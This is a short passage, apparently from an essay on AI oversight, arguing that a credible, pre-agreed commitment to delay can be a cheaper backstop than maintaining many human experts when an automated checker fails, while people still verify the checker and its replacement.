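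For many of the checks that matter most in AI, then, a commitment to delay could be cheaper and safer than keeping a large reserve of experts in practice. The commitment has to be credible, which probably means deciding in advance who can order the delay and making sure that person doesn't lose money by doing so. It also can't replace the experts entirely, because people still have to notice when the checker has stopped working properly and establish that its replacement is good enough to end the delay.
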